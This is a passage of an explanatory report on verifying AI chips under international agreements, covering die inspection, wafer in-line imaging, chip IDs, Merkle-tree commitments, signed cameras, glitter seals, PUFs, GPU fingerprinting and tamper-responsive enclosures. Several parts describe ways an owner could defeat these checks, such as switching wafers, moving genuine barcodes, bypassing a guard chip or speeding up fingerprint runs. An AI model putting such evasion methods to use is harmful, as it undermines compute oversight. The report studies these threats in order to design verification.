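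Counting the blocks also shows what the factory made, which may differ from what works. No version of the H100 that NVIDIA describes uses all 144 multiprocessors in the full design. The SXM5 version uses 132 and a plug-in card version uses 114, though both have the same die design. The full design also has 60 MB of shared on-chip memory, but both products offer 50 MB. A photograph of the blocks would probably look the same for both versions.

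The memory stacks raise the same problem. Someone looking from above would count six blocks, but only five store data. Both versions have five working stacks and 80 GB in total, but they use different generations of memory, HBM3 on the module and HBM2e on the card.

These differences matter for any commitment that depends on performance, such as a rule that allows the slower version and forbids the faster one, or counts them differently towards a limit. To check compliance with such a rule, the inspector would have to combine the photograph with a speed test and make sure that the owner couldn't slow the chip down during the test. The photograph would be more useful for checking a limit on the number of H100s, because either version is recognizable in it as an H100.

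Infrared inspection couldn't confirm that the circuits inside a multiprocessor match the design, or that nobody has added a few gates to the part of the chip that handles cryptographic keys.

### Backside power delivery

In a conventional chip, all the wiring is on the front side, where power and signal wires share limited space. Backside power delivery moves the power wires to the other side of the transistors, which leaves more room for signal wires and shortens the current's path. The transistors then lie between two sets of metal layers. An infrared camera would encounter metal on either side of the chip, and the metal on the back would block laser microscopes that read circuits from that side.

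An inspector could not polish off the metal on the back like a thin film. *TSMCのA16プロセスの詳細が判明！* (大原, 2026), a Japanese analysis, counts four layers on the back in Intel's version, added to 14 on the front. In TSMC's version, for a process called A16, contacts connect the rear wiring directly to the transistors, so removing that wiring would cut off their power. An analyst could still reach the transistors of a sample chip with an electron microscope, but would have to remove those layers first.

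Factories use backside power less widely than a reader of Huang's blog suggested in calling it already standard in high-end processors. The newsletter article *Backside Power Delivery, Explained* (Sean, 2026) reported late in 2026 that Intel was shipping the technology in its 18A process, while TSMC's A16 remained a target for 2026 and had not produced revenue. TSMC has completed development of A16 and plans to start mass production in the fourth quarter, according to a Taiwanese report relayed in *TSMC Completes 1.6nm A16 Chip Process* (International Business Times, 2026). Nvidia's H100, Blackwell and Rubin all use earlier TSMC processes that keep the power wiring on the front.

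That leaves accelerators already in service open to infrared inspection, at least where someone can uncover the silicon, but this is likely to change for later models. TSMC is aiming A16 at AI and high-performance chips before phones, because the process should make chips 8 to 10% faster than its predecessor at the same power. Digital Citizen's *TSMC’s A16 node brings backside power to its Angstrom era chips* gives 2027 or 2028 as the expected date for the first products. An agreement that relied on infrared images of accelerators could therefore lose its inspection method within a few years of starting.

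### Inspecting a smaller chip instead

Another approach is to inspect a small chip that has some control over the accelerator, rather than the accelerator itself. Servers already contain candidates. *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023), an Nvidia white paper, describes an external microcontroller that Nvidia introduced with the generation before the H100. It checks whether the GPU's firmware, the built-in software that starts and manages the chip, is still valid. The server's motherboard also has a board management controller, a small computer with its own network connection. Technicians use it to update firmware, read temperatures and switch the power on or off, even when the main processor isn't running.

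Inspecting these chips in their current form would provide limited assurance. The H100's secret identity key is stored in fuses on the GPU die, not in the external microcontroller. The circuit that checks the key is also on the die, which is the hardest part to inspect. At each full reset, the chip generates a separate key for signing attestation reports, and the identity key certifies it. Nertney states that the manufacturing process destroys all copies of the private identity key, but an inspector can't confirm this from a photograph. The white paper also excludes "sophisticated physical attacks" from the threats that the H100 is meant to withstand. An owner trying to evade an agreement would have the chip and the time to attempt such an attack.

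Huang advises storing the keys in a chip designed for inspection. In bunniestudios' 2024 project update, he estimates that a careful design at 22 or 28 nm could run at more than a billion cycles per second, enough to store secrets and encrypt data in bulk. He also expects this generation to remain the cheapest per transistor, because it is the last that factories can make with flat transistors and a single exposure for each layer.

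The earlier studies suggest how to build one. The designer would publish the layout, specify a mirror polish and lightly doped silicon, and keep plastic, paint and heatsinks off the back. The designer would also use the factory's approved memory blocks, avoid cells that look alike from behind, and connect any spare gates to a scan chain that inspectors can use. The Baochip-1x already has some of these features, and it is small enough that inspectors could image every chip instead of a sample. An older process such as 130 nm would make the gates easier to count, but the chip would be larger and slower.

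The remaining difficulty is the connection between the two chips. A trustworthy guard chip can sign only the information it receives, and if the accelerator reports its own activity, altered hardware could send the guard false information. The guard therefore needs control over something the accelerator can't run without, such as its firmware, power or network links. Monitoring the traffic wouldn't be enough by itself, because the H100 in confidential mode encrypts everything that enters or leaves it, and a guard without the session keys couldn't read the data. The flexHEG processor, one proposal for AI agreements, would put such a guard beside the accelerator.

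The owner could also remove the guard after the inspection, or add wires that bypass it. The guard would need an enclosure that shows signs of tampering, and inspectors would still have to check the board for extra connections. But the enclosure and the board's connections are larger and simpler than the gates of an H100, and publishing the guard's design would not require Nvidia to publish its GPU design.

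### Bloomberg's claim about server boards, 2018

In October 2018, Jordan Robertson and Michael Riley reported in *The Big Hack*, a Bloomberg Businessweek article, that Chinese operatives had arranged for factories to put tiny chips on motherboards made for Supermicro. They relied mainly on unnamed sources and reported that altered boards had reached almost 30 companies, including Apple and Amazon. The implant supposedly looked like an ordinary small component and let attackers in through the board management controller. In one case it was allegedly thin enough to fit between the layers of the board.

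Apple, Amazon and Supermicro denied the story in detail. The US Department of Homeland Security and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said they had no reason to doubt the denials by Apple and Amazon. Joe FitzPatrick, a hardware security specialist quoted in the article, later said its account closely resembled hypothetical attacks he had described to the reporters. In December, Supermicro announced an outside firm had tested a sample of its boards and found no malicious hardware. Bloomberg stood by its reporting and published a longer account in 2021, but neither article offered an altered board that outsiders could examine.

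Inspecting a single board could have settled whether such an implant existed. An inspector would have compared the board with Supermicro's drawings and looked for a component that didn't belong. An X-ray would have helped to find one inside the board. The inspector could then have removed the part and examined it under a microscope to see whether it held a processor and memory or was the simple component it appeared to be. This would have needed no advanced equipment. Proving who had put it there would have taken other evidence, such as factory records.

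Finding clean boards doesn't prove that no others were altered. If one board in 1,000 had an implant, a random sample of 100 would miss every altered board about 90% of the time (0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90). A sample would need about 3,000 boards to have a 95% chance of including at least one. These figures assume random sampling from all the boards sold, but an attacker would probably have altered boards meant for particular customers. Supermicro's test is therefore good evidence against widespread tampering but much weaker evidence against a few targeted implants. Still, the burden of proof was on Bloomberg, and the lack of an altered board seriously weakens its claim that implants reached so many companies.

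### China's questions about the H20, 2025

Nvidia designed the H20, a less powerful relative of the H100, for China to comply with US export rules. On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the chip. The regulator cited calls by US lawmakers for location tracking in exported chips. It also claimed that American AI experts had said Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. It published no technical evidence that the H20 contained tracking or remote shutdown technology.

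Nvidia replied that its chips have no backdoors that would let anyone access or control them remotely. A few days later David Reber, its chief security officer, published *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.* He argued against building kill switches into chips because hackers and hostile governments could discover and use them.

This dispute was about the intended design, so comparing one H20 with another would not have helped. Inspection could have answered the narrower question of whether the module contained a satellite receiver or a mobile-phone radio. Both need an antenna and other parts, which an inspector could look for on the board, using X-rays to find any hidden inside it. But a chip's location can also be estimated without a radio, by measuring how quickly it responds to messages from servers in known places. This method needs only software, a network connection and a key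 to prove which chip is responding.

A remote shutdown feature would be even harder to rule out. The logic could be too small to make out within a single infrared spot, or it could be entirely in the firmware, which an image of the die would not show. According to Nertney, Nvidia writes and signs all the firmware that runs on the H100, and began encrypting firmware several years earlier to make it harder for attackers to study. The encryption also hinders customers who want to check the firmware themselves. If the H20 works the same way, the regulator would have needed the firmware's source code, the chip's design and a way to confirm that the products sold in China matched both.

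Chinese buyers could reduce the risk without settling the dispute. They could record the traffic to and from the servers and look for unexplained messages, or keep the servers off the internet. Keeping them offline would block a shutdown command from outside, but a timer already inside the chip could still shut it down.

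## Records and photographs made during manufacture

Most of the circuit in a finished AI accelerator is buried, but every layer was exposed at some point during manufacture. Factories photograph and measure these layers to catch defects, and they number each die. The plants that later mount the chips on circuit boards also photograph the parts. Years later, an inspector could compare a chip with these records. This only works if nobody has falsified the records and the inspector can tell which record belongs to which chip.

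### Images taken on the production line

A factory builds chips one layer at a time on a wafer, a thin disc of silicon that holds many dies. Between layers, it can inspect the wafer with optical or electron-beam tools. Images taken then can reveal changes to the middle wiring layers, which infrared cameras and the Bochum method both miss, and taking them doesn't damage the chip.

Effendi Leobandung of IBM presented a security method based on these measurements, known as in-line data, at a NIST workshop in January 2026. *Chip Traceability Viewpoint* (Andersen, Eilertson and colleagues, 2026), NIST's page on the session, describes the method as a non-destructive way to detect malicious tampering during fabrication. Two earlier IBM patent documents that list Leobandung as an inventor explain how such a method could work.

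The basic step is to photograph each new layer and compare its shapes with the design. *ML-enabled assured microelectronics manufacturing* (Jacob, Damoulakis and colleagues, 2021) describes a patented version that compares three-dimensional images built from the design files with images built from factory measurements. It is meant to catch a factory that swaps a mask or adds an extra one.

*Secure Inspection And Marking Of Semiconductor Wafers For Trusted Manufacturing Thereof* (Leobandung, 2021) explains how a dishonest factory could still get round these checks by switching wafers. After a trusted inspector approves the fifth layer and returns the wafer to the production line, the factory could set that wafer aside, take another with a trojan in its fifth layer, and build a correct sixth layer on top. The inspector would then see only the sixth layer, which matches the design. Checking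 the fifth again would mean removing the sixth, which would damage the wafer.

Leobandung proposes marking the wafer after each successful check. The inspector implants atoms of an inert element in the back of the wafer and records their type, position and depth. If the marks are missing at the end, someone has switched the wafer. This works only if the factory can't find the marks and copy them.

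The other patent, *Secure wafer inspection and identification* (Lie, Leobandung and colleagues, 2021), instead identifies a wafer by its own irregularities. Each layer is slightly out of line with the one below, and the sizes of its features vary a little. The inspector measures both effects on small reference structures spread across the wafer. Each layer's structures are placed where they won't cover the earlier ones. After the factory adds another layer, the inspector measures the old structures again and confirms that it is the same wafer if the measurements match.

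The patent allows these structures to sit in the kerf, the strips between dies where a saw will cut the wafer apart. Structures placed there can identify a wafer but not a finished chip, because the cutting destroys them. Inspectors would need another way to trace a chip to its wafer. A patent doesn't have to include a test, so the method would need a trial like the one in Bochum to show how many planted changes it catches.

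The main advantage of photographing chips during manufacture, if it works, is coverage. *Hardware Trojan Detection Using Unsupervised Deep Learning* (2022) warns that a factory could use a second set of masks to put a trojan in only a few chips of a batch. Anyone who cuts open a handful of chips would probably miss it. Images of every layer on every wafer would include the altered chips, but according to Lie and colleagues, factories usually check only a sample of their output.

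### Electronic chip IDs

An electronic chip ID (ECID) is a number that the factory stores permanently in a die. It contains the production lot, the wafer number, the die's position on the wafer and the test program used, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Fingerprinting Chips for Traceability*. Two dies can't come from the same spot on the same wafer, so no two should have the same ID. According to IEEE-USA InSight, the testing standard IEEE 1149.1-2013 lets chip makers extend the ID with the highest speed and temperature at which the chip passed its tests. The recorded speed could help an inspector tell apart two versions of an accelerator that use the same die.

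The factory writes each chip's ID, usually by blowing microscopic fuses, while testing the wafer and before cutting it into chips. An inspector can read the ID by connecting a cheap adapter to test pins on the circuit board, without opening the package. As with scan chains, this works only if the maker has left the connection usable. Chip IDs are common in processors but "far from universal", according to SC Magazine's *Detecting and reducing counterfeit chips*.

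A blown fuse can't be restored. An attacker could corrupt the chip's ID by blowing more fuses, but couldn't change it to a number of their choice without opening the package and rewiring the die with a focused ion beam.

Copying an ID is easier for anyone who has chips with unused fuses. Moyer's *PUFs Generate Native Keys to Secure SoCs* describes an imaginary company whose processors report their IDs over the internet. When several processors report the same ID, the company knows that someone is making counterfeits, but not which chip is real. A chip with altered circuits could also report a false ID, just as it could forge an attestation.

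Some designers therefore use a physically unclonable function (PUF), which gets its number from accidental differences between transistors. In one type, the chip reads a block of SRAM just after the power comes on. Each memory cell tends to start as a one or a zero, depending on tiny variations in its transistors, and error correction compensates for the few cells that vary from one start to the next. Because these variations are accidental, the pattern is very hard to copy. But it can show where the chip came from only if the factory measured and recorded it.

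#### Linking the ID to the package

At each stage of packaging, cameras scan a code on the substrate, the small board under the die. The factory then engraves a barcode on the package and links it to the substrate's code, so it can trace a finished part back through its production history.

AMD offers its customers some of this information. They scan a barcode or enter a serial number and receive a digitally signed record of the lot, the wafer, the die's position on it and the factory. The signature confirms that AMD issued the record and that nobody has changed it. But if a smuggler moves a genuine barcode onto another part, anyone who scans it will get a genuine record for the wrong chip. An inspector should therefore compare the record with the ID stored in the die, which ought to give the same lot, wafer and position.

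AMD's Prabhu Jayanna has argued for independent audits so that customers don't have to take a maker's word for its records, according to SEMI's *Silicon Provenance* (2026). Companies may take a while to agree on a common system. Lightman, Amberiadis and Rekhi report in *Semiconductor Supply Chain & Traceability Effort at NIST* (2026) that companies at the January workshop were willing to align on standards but reluctant to expose proprietary data, and few wanted to give up their internal systems. They also couldn't agree on who should pay. NIST plans to build a prototype and will probably hold another workshop in spring 2027.

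### A public commitment to TSMC's records

An agreement on AI chips needs a trustworthy list of the chips that exist. In the Substack post *TSMC most definitely has a golden record of all AI chips*, nacicankaya proposes starting with the records of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most AI chips. TSMC would publish a short cryptographic fingerprint of its list of chip IDs but keep the IDs secret. Anyone who later saw the list could use the fingerprint to check whether it had changed.

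The post focuses mainly on insider threats. In August 2025 Taiwanese authorities detained three people, including current and former TSMC employees, over the alleged theft of process secrets. nacicankaya argues that insiders who can photograph secrets might also be able to delete records of smuggled chips. A fingerprint published now would also be more credible than one published during a dispute, when one side might suspect TSMC of giving in to pressure. The proposal assumes that TSMC has kept a complete archive. This is likely, since factories use chip IDs to trace defects, but nacicankaya infers it from industry practice and doesn't cite a statement from TSMC.

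#### How a Merkle tree works

The fingerprint would come from a Merkle tree, which combines hashes in pairs until only one is left. Suppose TSMC has made four chips with the IDs A, B, C and D. It hashes each ID, then hashes the results two at a time. TSMC publishes only the last hash, called the root. In the table, H means "the hash of" and + means joining two values end to end.

| Value | Calculation | If someone later changes C |
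|---|---|---|
| h1 | H(A) | Same |
| h2 | H(B) | Same |
| h3 | H(C) | Different |
| h4 | H(D) | Same |
| h12 | H(h1 + h2) | Same |
| h34 | H(h3 + h4) | Different |
| Root | H(h12 + h34) | Different |

If an insider deletes C or replaces it with another ID, every hash on the path from C to the root changes. The new root no longer matches the published one, and with a good hash function nobody can find a false list that gives the same root. The mismatch shows that the list has changed but can't restore the original entry, so someone also needs to keep a backup.

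TSMC could prove that one chip is on the list without showing the others. For chip C, it would give the inspector the chip's ID, h4 and h12. The inspector would calculate h3, then h34, then the root, and compare the root with the published value. For a list of about a million chips (2²⁰), the proof would need only 20 extra hashes. Chip IDs follow a regular pattern, so someone who received h4 might work out D by trying likely values. To prevent this, TSMC should add a random number to each ID before hashing it.

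The technique would cost very little, and browsers already rely on it to check website certificates. TSMC could also apply it to accelerators it has already sold.

#### False entries at the start

The tree protects whatever list TSMC puts into it, even if the list is wrong. If TSMC makes a fifth chip, E, and leaves it off the list, the root will still match the four-chip list. The same is true if TSMC enters a false ID for C. An inspector who found E in a data centre would notice that it wasn't on the list, but nothing in the tree shows that E exists.

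In a footnote, nacicankaya calls this threat "somewhat contrived", because someone would have had to make secret chips before governments had much reason to want them, and keep TSMC's staff from revealing it. That argument is good for chips made years ago but much weaker for chips made once an agreement is in force or expected, because governments would then have a clear reason to keep some chips out of the records.

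The number of IDs would also differ from the number of accelerators. The factory writes the IDs before packaging, so the list could include dies that never became working products. Each Blackwell accelerator also has two main dies. Inspectors would need packaging records to count the accelerators, and sales and shipping records to find out where the chips went. nacicankaya cites a 2019 proposal by Zhang and Guin in which each company that handles a chip signs the chip's ID when passing it on.

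### Monitoring production directly

If a factory might leave chips off its list, inspectors could watch the chips being made. A draft treaty on the website If Anyone Builds It would have inspectors monitor the production of memory stacks and processor dies, and then packaging, testing and server assembly. It also suggests tracking the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines that print the finest patterns on advanced chips.

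According to the draft's notes, this is feasible because few companies are involved. Nvidia designs most AI chips, and TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced processor dies. Most AI chips use versions of TSMC's 5 nm process, which probably runs at only two or three plants, though the list of plants would change as chips move to newer processes. Two or three companies dominate high-bandwidth memory, and only the Dutch company ASML makes EUV machines. Inspectors could recognise today's AI chips by their large amount of high-bandwidth memory and their circuits for matrix multiplication, a common calculation in AI.

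Monitoring several steps would let inspectors check one company's figures against another's. An H100 needs five working stacks of memory, so a million H100s need five million. If memory makers had delivered 5.5 million for that product, the extra half million would be enough for 100,000 undeclared accelerators. Those stacks could also be faulty, in storage or in other products, so inspectors would have to follow up before drawing a conclusion. But anyone hiding that many chips would have to falsify the records of more than one company.

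Such monitoring would mainly show how many chips exist. Inspectors who counted wafers and packages could not tell whether the circuits matched the design without images of each layer, which factories would be much more reluctant to share. A government could also try to build a secret production line. According to the draft's notes, the supply chain is hard to copy in secret, which is plausible for EUV machines as long as one company makes them all.

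### Photographs from board assembly

The next set of pictures comes from the plants that assemble circuit boards. A placement machine picks up each component, photographs it to check its position, and places it on the board. Another camera then checks the finished board for missing or crooked parts. Plants that keep these pictures have a record of every visible component on every board.

Software can use the pictures to look for counterfeits. It reads the maker's logo, part number and date code, then compares the lettering, surface texture, first-pin mark and metal leads with pictures of earlier parts from the same maker. A new production lot should have a new date code, but the rest of the part should look much the same. If the lettering and texture have changed too, someone may have sanded off the original markings and printed new ones.

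Like any check of the package alone, comparing it with records made during manufacture would miss a chip from an unauthorized production run (a "ghost shift") or a genuine package with the wrong die inside. A legitimate change of supplier could also cause a false alarm.

The photographs would be more useful for checking whether a board has changed since it left the factory. An inspector could compare an accelerator module with its own assembly photograph and look for added or replaced parts, without guessing what is normal for that model. In a case like the one Bloomberg alleged, however, the factory accused of adding the implant would also have taken the photographs. A component between the layers of the board wouldn't appear in them.

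The accuracy of these checks is hard to judge. Developers can point to counterfeits their software has caught, but these examples don't show how many it misses. An independent test would mix known fakes with genuine parts and count the misses and false alarms.

### Cameras that sign their pictures

Someone could edit or fabricate a factory's photographs. To protect against this, some cameras sign a hash of each image with a secret key stored in their hardware, so any later edit makes the signature invalid. Starling Lab's *Authenticated Camera Capture* describes work with Canon, Leica and Reuters on such cameras.

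The signature protects the image only after it is signed. Under a widely used standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), the camera's main processor signs the picture, according to PetaPixel's *Researchers Come Up With Foolproof Method to Certify Real Photos* (2026). An attacker who opened the camera and fed false data into the connection between the sensor and the processor could get a valid signature on a fake picture.

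Engineers have tried to close this gap by signing closer to the sensor. *ProvCam* describes a camera module that produces its own proof that a video is authentic, so a checker has to trust only the module. The researchers built a prototype on an FPGA board and found that it hardly slowed recording.

In 2026, researchers from ETH Zurich and the Institute of Molecular and Clinical Ophthalmology Basel put a sensor and its signing circuits on the same chip (Cardes, Bürgel and colleagues, *In-sensor cryptographic signature generation*). The chip continuously hashes the data it records and signs the hashes, and the system then uploads them to a public register. The researchers made the prototype on an old 180 nm process and used it to record voltages from heart muscle cells, not images. The same design could work with an image sensor, but cost and large-scale production still need work, according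 to Electronics For You's *Chips Authenticate Data To Fight Deepfakes*.

The public register helps to date a recording, because the data must have existed by the time its hash was uploaded. But someone could have made the recording earlier and held it back. An inspector could guard against this by sending the camera a new random number to include in the signed data.

Even a perfect signature proves only that a particular camera, or someone who has extracted its key, produced the picture. The camera will also sign a photograph of a screen, a printed picture or a dummy chip. A factory could also photograph a genuine accelerator and ship a different one. *Signature for Objects*, by Hayashi, Asano and colleagues, makes the broader point that signing data taken from a physical object doesn't guarantee that nobody has altered or replaced the object.

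Leobandung addressed this problem for wafers by tying each inspection to marks or irregularities on the wafer itself. A signed photograph of a chip would likewise need to capture something hard to copy, such as the fine texture of its surface, and someone would have to take it before the chip left trusted hands.

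## Seals, surface fingerprints and protective enclosures

An inspector who returns to a data centre has to confirm that each accelerator is the one checked earlier and that nobody has opened it since. Random surface details can help with both, because they are easy to photograph and very hard to copy. The texture of an accelerator's surface identifies it, while a random pattern across a lid or a screw shows whether someone has opened it. Neither shows what circuit is inside, so the inspector has to check the accelerator before sealing it.

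### Matching a random pattern

Glitter nail polish makes a simple seal. The flakes settle over a screw at random positions and angles, and turning the screw breaks the pattern. A forger can see where each flake lies but has no practical way to place hundreds of new ones at the same positions and angles. Paper fibres and the fine roughness of plastic or metal are random in the same way. *Fighting Counterfeits with Cyber-Physical Synergy Based on Physically-Unclonable Identifiers of Paper Surface* (2024) cites work on tracing circuit boards through assembly by their surface patterns, without labels.

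The inspector first enrols the item, which means photographing the pattern while the item is still in trusted hands and storing the picture. On the next visit the inspector takes a second photograph under similar light. Software lines up the two pictures and gives them a score, and the inspector accepts the item if the score is above a threshold. A common score is the correlation coefficient:

R = Σ(A − Ā)(B − B̄) / √[Σ(A − Ā)² × Σ(B − B̄)²]

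A and B are the brightness of the same point in the two pictures, Ā and B̄ are the average brightness of each picture, and Σ sums over all points. Identical pictures score 1 and unrelated ones score about 0. Dust, scratches and changes in the light keep a genuine seal's score below 1.

The threshold therefore must allow for some error. The false match rate is the share of comparisons between different items that pass, and the false non-match rate is the share of comparisons between two pictures of the same item that fail. Raising the threshold reduces false matches but increases false non-matches.

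Neither rate shows how well the seal resists deliberate copying. *Optical nano artifact metrics using silicon random nanostructures* (2016) tested this on patterns that formed when rows of microscopic pillars collapsed at random. The researchers measured genuine patterns and used the measurements to make five kinds of clone. The clones' height statistics differed noticeably from those of the genuine patterns, so software could reject the clones before comparing any pictures. *Nano-Resolution Visual Identifiers Enable Secure Monitoring in Next-Generation Cyber-Physical Systems* (2022) proposes a similar screening step for branching patterns called dendrites, but calls it unnecessary for now because nobody can copy a dendrite.

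Other researchers count the possible patterns, as in *Hybrid Au-Si microspheres produced by laser ablation in liquid* (2022), where each tag consists of scattered gold and silicon particles. A scanner reads two optical signals at each point of a 40 × 40 grid and sorts each reading into one of three levels, which allows 3³²⁰⁰, or more than 10¹⁵⁰⁰, patterns. Two tags will therefore almost never match by chance, but a forger needs to copy only one pattern closely enough to pass the matching threshold.

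#### Holograms and serial numbers

Factories usually stamp holograms from a master, so all the stickers look alike. A hologram suggests that a sticker came from the right supplier, but anyone with a spare genuine sticker can replace a broken one. A printed serial number is different on each item, but anyone with a printer can copy it. A random pattern has no master, and even its maker would struggle to reproduce it.

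A glitter seal fails if the whole sticker comes off in one piece, as the serial-number labels allegedly did when smugglers used a hair dryer. The pattern has to be part of the item's surface, or the seal has to fall apart when someone lifts it. The inspector should also take the second photograph in person, because an owner could send an old picture. If that isn't possible, the inspector can ask for a view from an angle chosen on the spot. Glitter looks different from every angle, so one stored picture wouldn't be enough.

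### RAPTOR: telling tampering from ageing

A seal that spends years in a hot server changes even if nobody touches it. In *Authentication through residual attention-based processing of tampered optical responses* (2024), Wilson, Chen and colleagues at Purdue University tried to use a neural network called RAPTOR to distinguish this ageing from tampering. They let drops of water containing 75 nm gold particles dry on clean silicon. Under a microscope at 1,500× magnification, the particles appeared as bright spots on a dark background.

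Software measures the distance between every pair of spots. These distances stay the same if the inspector shifts or turns the sample. RAPTOR uses the 56 largest spots, which give 1,540 distances. It also compares spot sizes to match the spots in the second picture to those in the first.

The team took only 40 real pictures, cut about 2,400 particles out of them and rearranged these into 10,000 artificial pictures to train the software that finds the spots. It also simulated the ageing and the tampering. To imitate ageing, it moved each particle at random, typically by about 5% of the picture's width. To imitate tampering, it moved the particles by varying amounts, tore the surface apart along a line and filled the gap with new particles at the original density.

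RAPTOR classified 97.6% of the patterns correctly. A simpler method, which averages the distance from each particle to its nearest neighbour in the other picture, got 91.2% right. Two other standard methods scored 54.9% and 58.2%.

The 97.6% figure is RAPTOR's best average during training, and it combines false alarms with missed tampering. If the two error rates were equal, RAPTOR would flag about 240 of 10,000 untouched seals. Real ageing might cause fewer false alarms, because the simulated wear was deliberately severe, but it might also cause changes that the simulation left out, such as particles rubbing off.

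Dumé (2024), in *AI-assisted photonic detector identifies fake semiconductor chips*, reports that Wilson and colleagues embedded the particles in chip packaging, but their paper describes only bare silicon, so the method is less developed than the news report suggests. Each picture covers about 88 by 66 microns, so an inspector would need a landmark to find the same spot again. The simulation allowed for an error of roughly 8 microns. The software can check 1,000 patterns in 80 milliseconds, so the inspector would spend most of the time using the microscope. Wilson and colleagues acknowledge that the materials need more work before the method can handle unforeseen kinds of wear and tampering.

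### Physically unclonable functions

The gold pattern is a physically unclonable function (PUF), like the SRAM start-up patterns that some chips use as IDs. The input to the measurement is the "challenge" and the result is the "response". "Unclonable" means only that nobody has an affordable way to make a copy, so the protection can weaken as manufacturing technology improves.

A chip can also turn its PUF's response into a secret key whenever it needs one, so it doesn't have to store the key while the power is off. But the key still passes through wires and registers when the chip uses it. An attacker with a fine probe or a laser might read it there, according to *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), a report on the flexHEG proposal.

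Some PUFs, known as strong PUFs, accept so many challenges that the verifier never has to repeat one. This helps with identification, because an attacker can't reuse an old response. It helps less with protecting stored data, because the chip must produce the same key again to decrypt what it encrypted.

### Identifying a GPU by its behaviour

*GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026), presented at a workshop of the machine-learning conference ICML, treats an ordinary GPU as a strong PUF. The method is meant for checking a chip's location by timing its replies to servers in known places. If the chip identifies itself with a secret key, an owner who has extracted the key could move the chip and leave a decoy to answer with it. If the check uses a fingerprint instead, the decoy would have to behave like the original chip.

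A program makes the GPU's multiprocessors race to increase a shared counter. Each one records the number it finds, which shows its place in the order. Small differences between chips affect this order, and the results of many rounds form the fingerprint. The server sends a random number, called a seed, which determines which thread in each multiprocessor takes part and how long it waits. A new seed gives a new fingerprint, so the owner can't reuse an old answer.

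Tee and Happel rented 24 Nvidia H200s from a cloud provider and ran the program ten times on each GPU with each of two seeds, 480 runs in all. They used eight of every ten runs for enrolment and the other two for testing. From a single run, the software picked the right GPU 98.8% of the time. When it used the better match from two runs, it was right every time, but with so few GPUs the 95% confidence interval extends down to 98.5%.

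These results show that the fingerprints can distinguish 24 chips of the same model under the conditions of the test. They don't yet establish that the fingerprints stay the same after a chip travels, restarts or heats up. The software always chose the closest enrolled GPU, so its accuracy doesn't show how often it would reject an unenrolled one, such as a decoy.

Timing is a bigger problem for checking location. A run takes about 2.9 seconds, so if an owner made it 1% faster, the reply would be ready 29 milliseconds early. Light travels about 8,700 km in that time. Because the signal has to go there and back, the chip could be up to 4,300 km further away without the reply arriving late. Tee and Happel recognise that an owner might speed up the program or simulate the chip, and call for repeated red-team tests.

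Enrolment would also occupy a GPU for almost 12 hours if the verifier used one new seed a day for five years. That requires 1,825 seeds, each run eight times. The verifier would have to keep the results secret, because anyone who had them could answer in place of the chip.

An earlier method, DrawnApart, identified GPUs through a web browser. In a test on 2,550 devices, it extended the average time a website could track a user from 17.5 to 28 days, according to Bitdefender's *Researchers discover how to use GPU based fingerprinting for user tracking*. *DRAWNAPART* (Laor, Mehanna and colleagues, 2026) extends the work to detecting devices that pretend to be others. The 2,550-device test was much larger than the one on H200s, but its devices had 1,605 different GPU configurations, and it is harder to pick out one chip among thousands of the same model.

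### Enclosures that detect opening

A GPU with a probe attached might still produce the right fingerprint. To keep probes away, designers can put the chip in an enclosure that reacts when someone opens or drills into it. Petrie and Aarne describe three ways to do this.

| Type of enclosure | Effect of opening it | Battery needed | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tamper-evident | Leaves a trace | Probably not | Someone has to inspect it, and the chip keeps working until then |
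| PUF in the walls | Damages the pattern that produces the key | No | Measuring the pattern can take seconds, which may be too slow |
| Tamper-responsive | Sensors trigger the erasure of keys or disable the chip | Yes, to work when the power is off | A false alarm can wipe or destroy working hardware |

Many enclosures contain a mesh, a thin conductor that zigzags through the walls. A circuit keeps measuring the mesh's resistance or capacitance, which changes if a drill cuts or disturbs it. Other sensors can detect lasers, radiation and unusual voltages or temperatures.

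IBM already sells tamper-responsive devices that protect cryptographic keys. The IBM 4767, a card that plugs into a server, has a mesh, voltage and temperature sensors, and circuitry that erases the keys, according to *Anti Tamper Radio* (2022). It has the highest of four ratings under FIPS 140, a US government standard for such devices. Petrie and Aarne count four devices with this rating, from IBM and Private Machines, and say that nobody has publicly broken them. However, an attacker has broken an older IBM device.

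#### Prototypes

Security meshes are usually expensive because manufacturers make them from special materials. In *High Fidelity Security Mesh Monitoring using Low-Cost, Embedded Time Domain Reflectometry*, Götte and Scheuermann (2026) built a monitor that works with ordinary circuit boards, using parts costing less than €10. It sends a sharp electrical pulse along the mesh and times the echoes, which form a fingerprint of the whole path. A probe or a new solder joint adds its own echo. The monitor can separate echoes less than 200 picoseconds apart, which corresponds to about 1.5 cm of a typical circuit board trace.

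The mesh detected every attack in the tests, including an oscilloscope probe and fine soldering. This is good evidence that a cheap mesh can catch skilled tampering. But untested attacks might still succeed, and a mesh around an accelerator would have to keep working through years of heating and cooling.

The *Anti Tamper Radio* system detects tampering without a mesh. A transmitter inside the enclosure sends out radio waves, and a receiver measures how they bounce off the contents. Moving a part or inserting an object changes the measurement and sets off an alarm. Petrie and Aarne note that the published detection tests used only metal probes, so the results provide little evidence about plastic or glass ones.

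A sensor can also protect the chip's own package. *Goos-Hänchen-Shift Photonic Sensor for Nanometer-Scale Delayering and Tamper Detection in Semiconductor Packages* (2026) describes one that uses light to detect the removal of a few nanometres of material. A beam that reflects off the inside of a surface shifts slightly sideways, and the shift changes when someone thins the material. The sensor is meant to detect attacks from the front of the chip, so an AI accelerator would also need protection for its exposed back.

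TamperSec, the company where Happel works, is developing sensor-lined enclosures for AI hardware. It aims to stop even nanometre-scale changes to a chip, which an attacker would need a machine such as a focused ion beam to make. Outsiders would need results from independent attacks on the finished product to judge whether the enclosures achieve this.

#### Erasing the keys or disabling the chip

Erasing the keys protects secrets and stops the chip from signing further reports. But the owner still has a working accelerator and may be able to run it without the keys. An agreement that restricts future use would therefore need a stronger response to tampering. One option is to encrypt the firmware with a key that is destroyed when someone opens the enclosure. Petrie and Aarne point out, however, that a single leaked copy of the firmware could unlock every accelerator that uses it.

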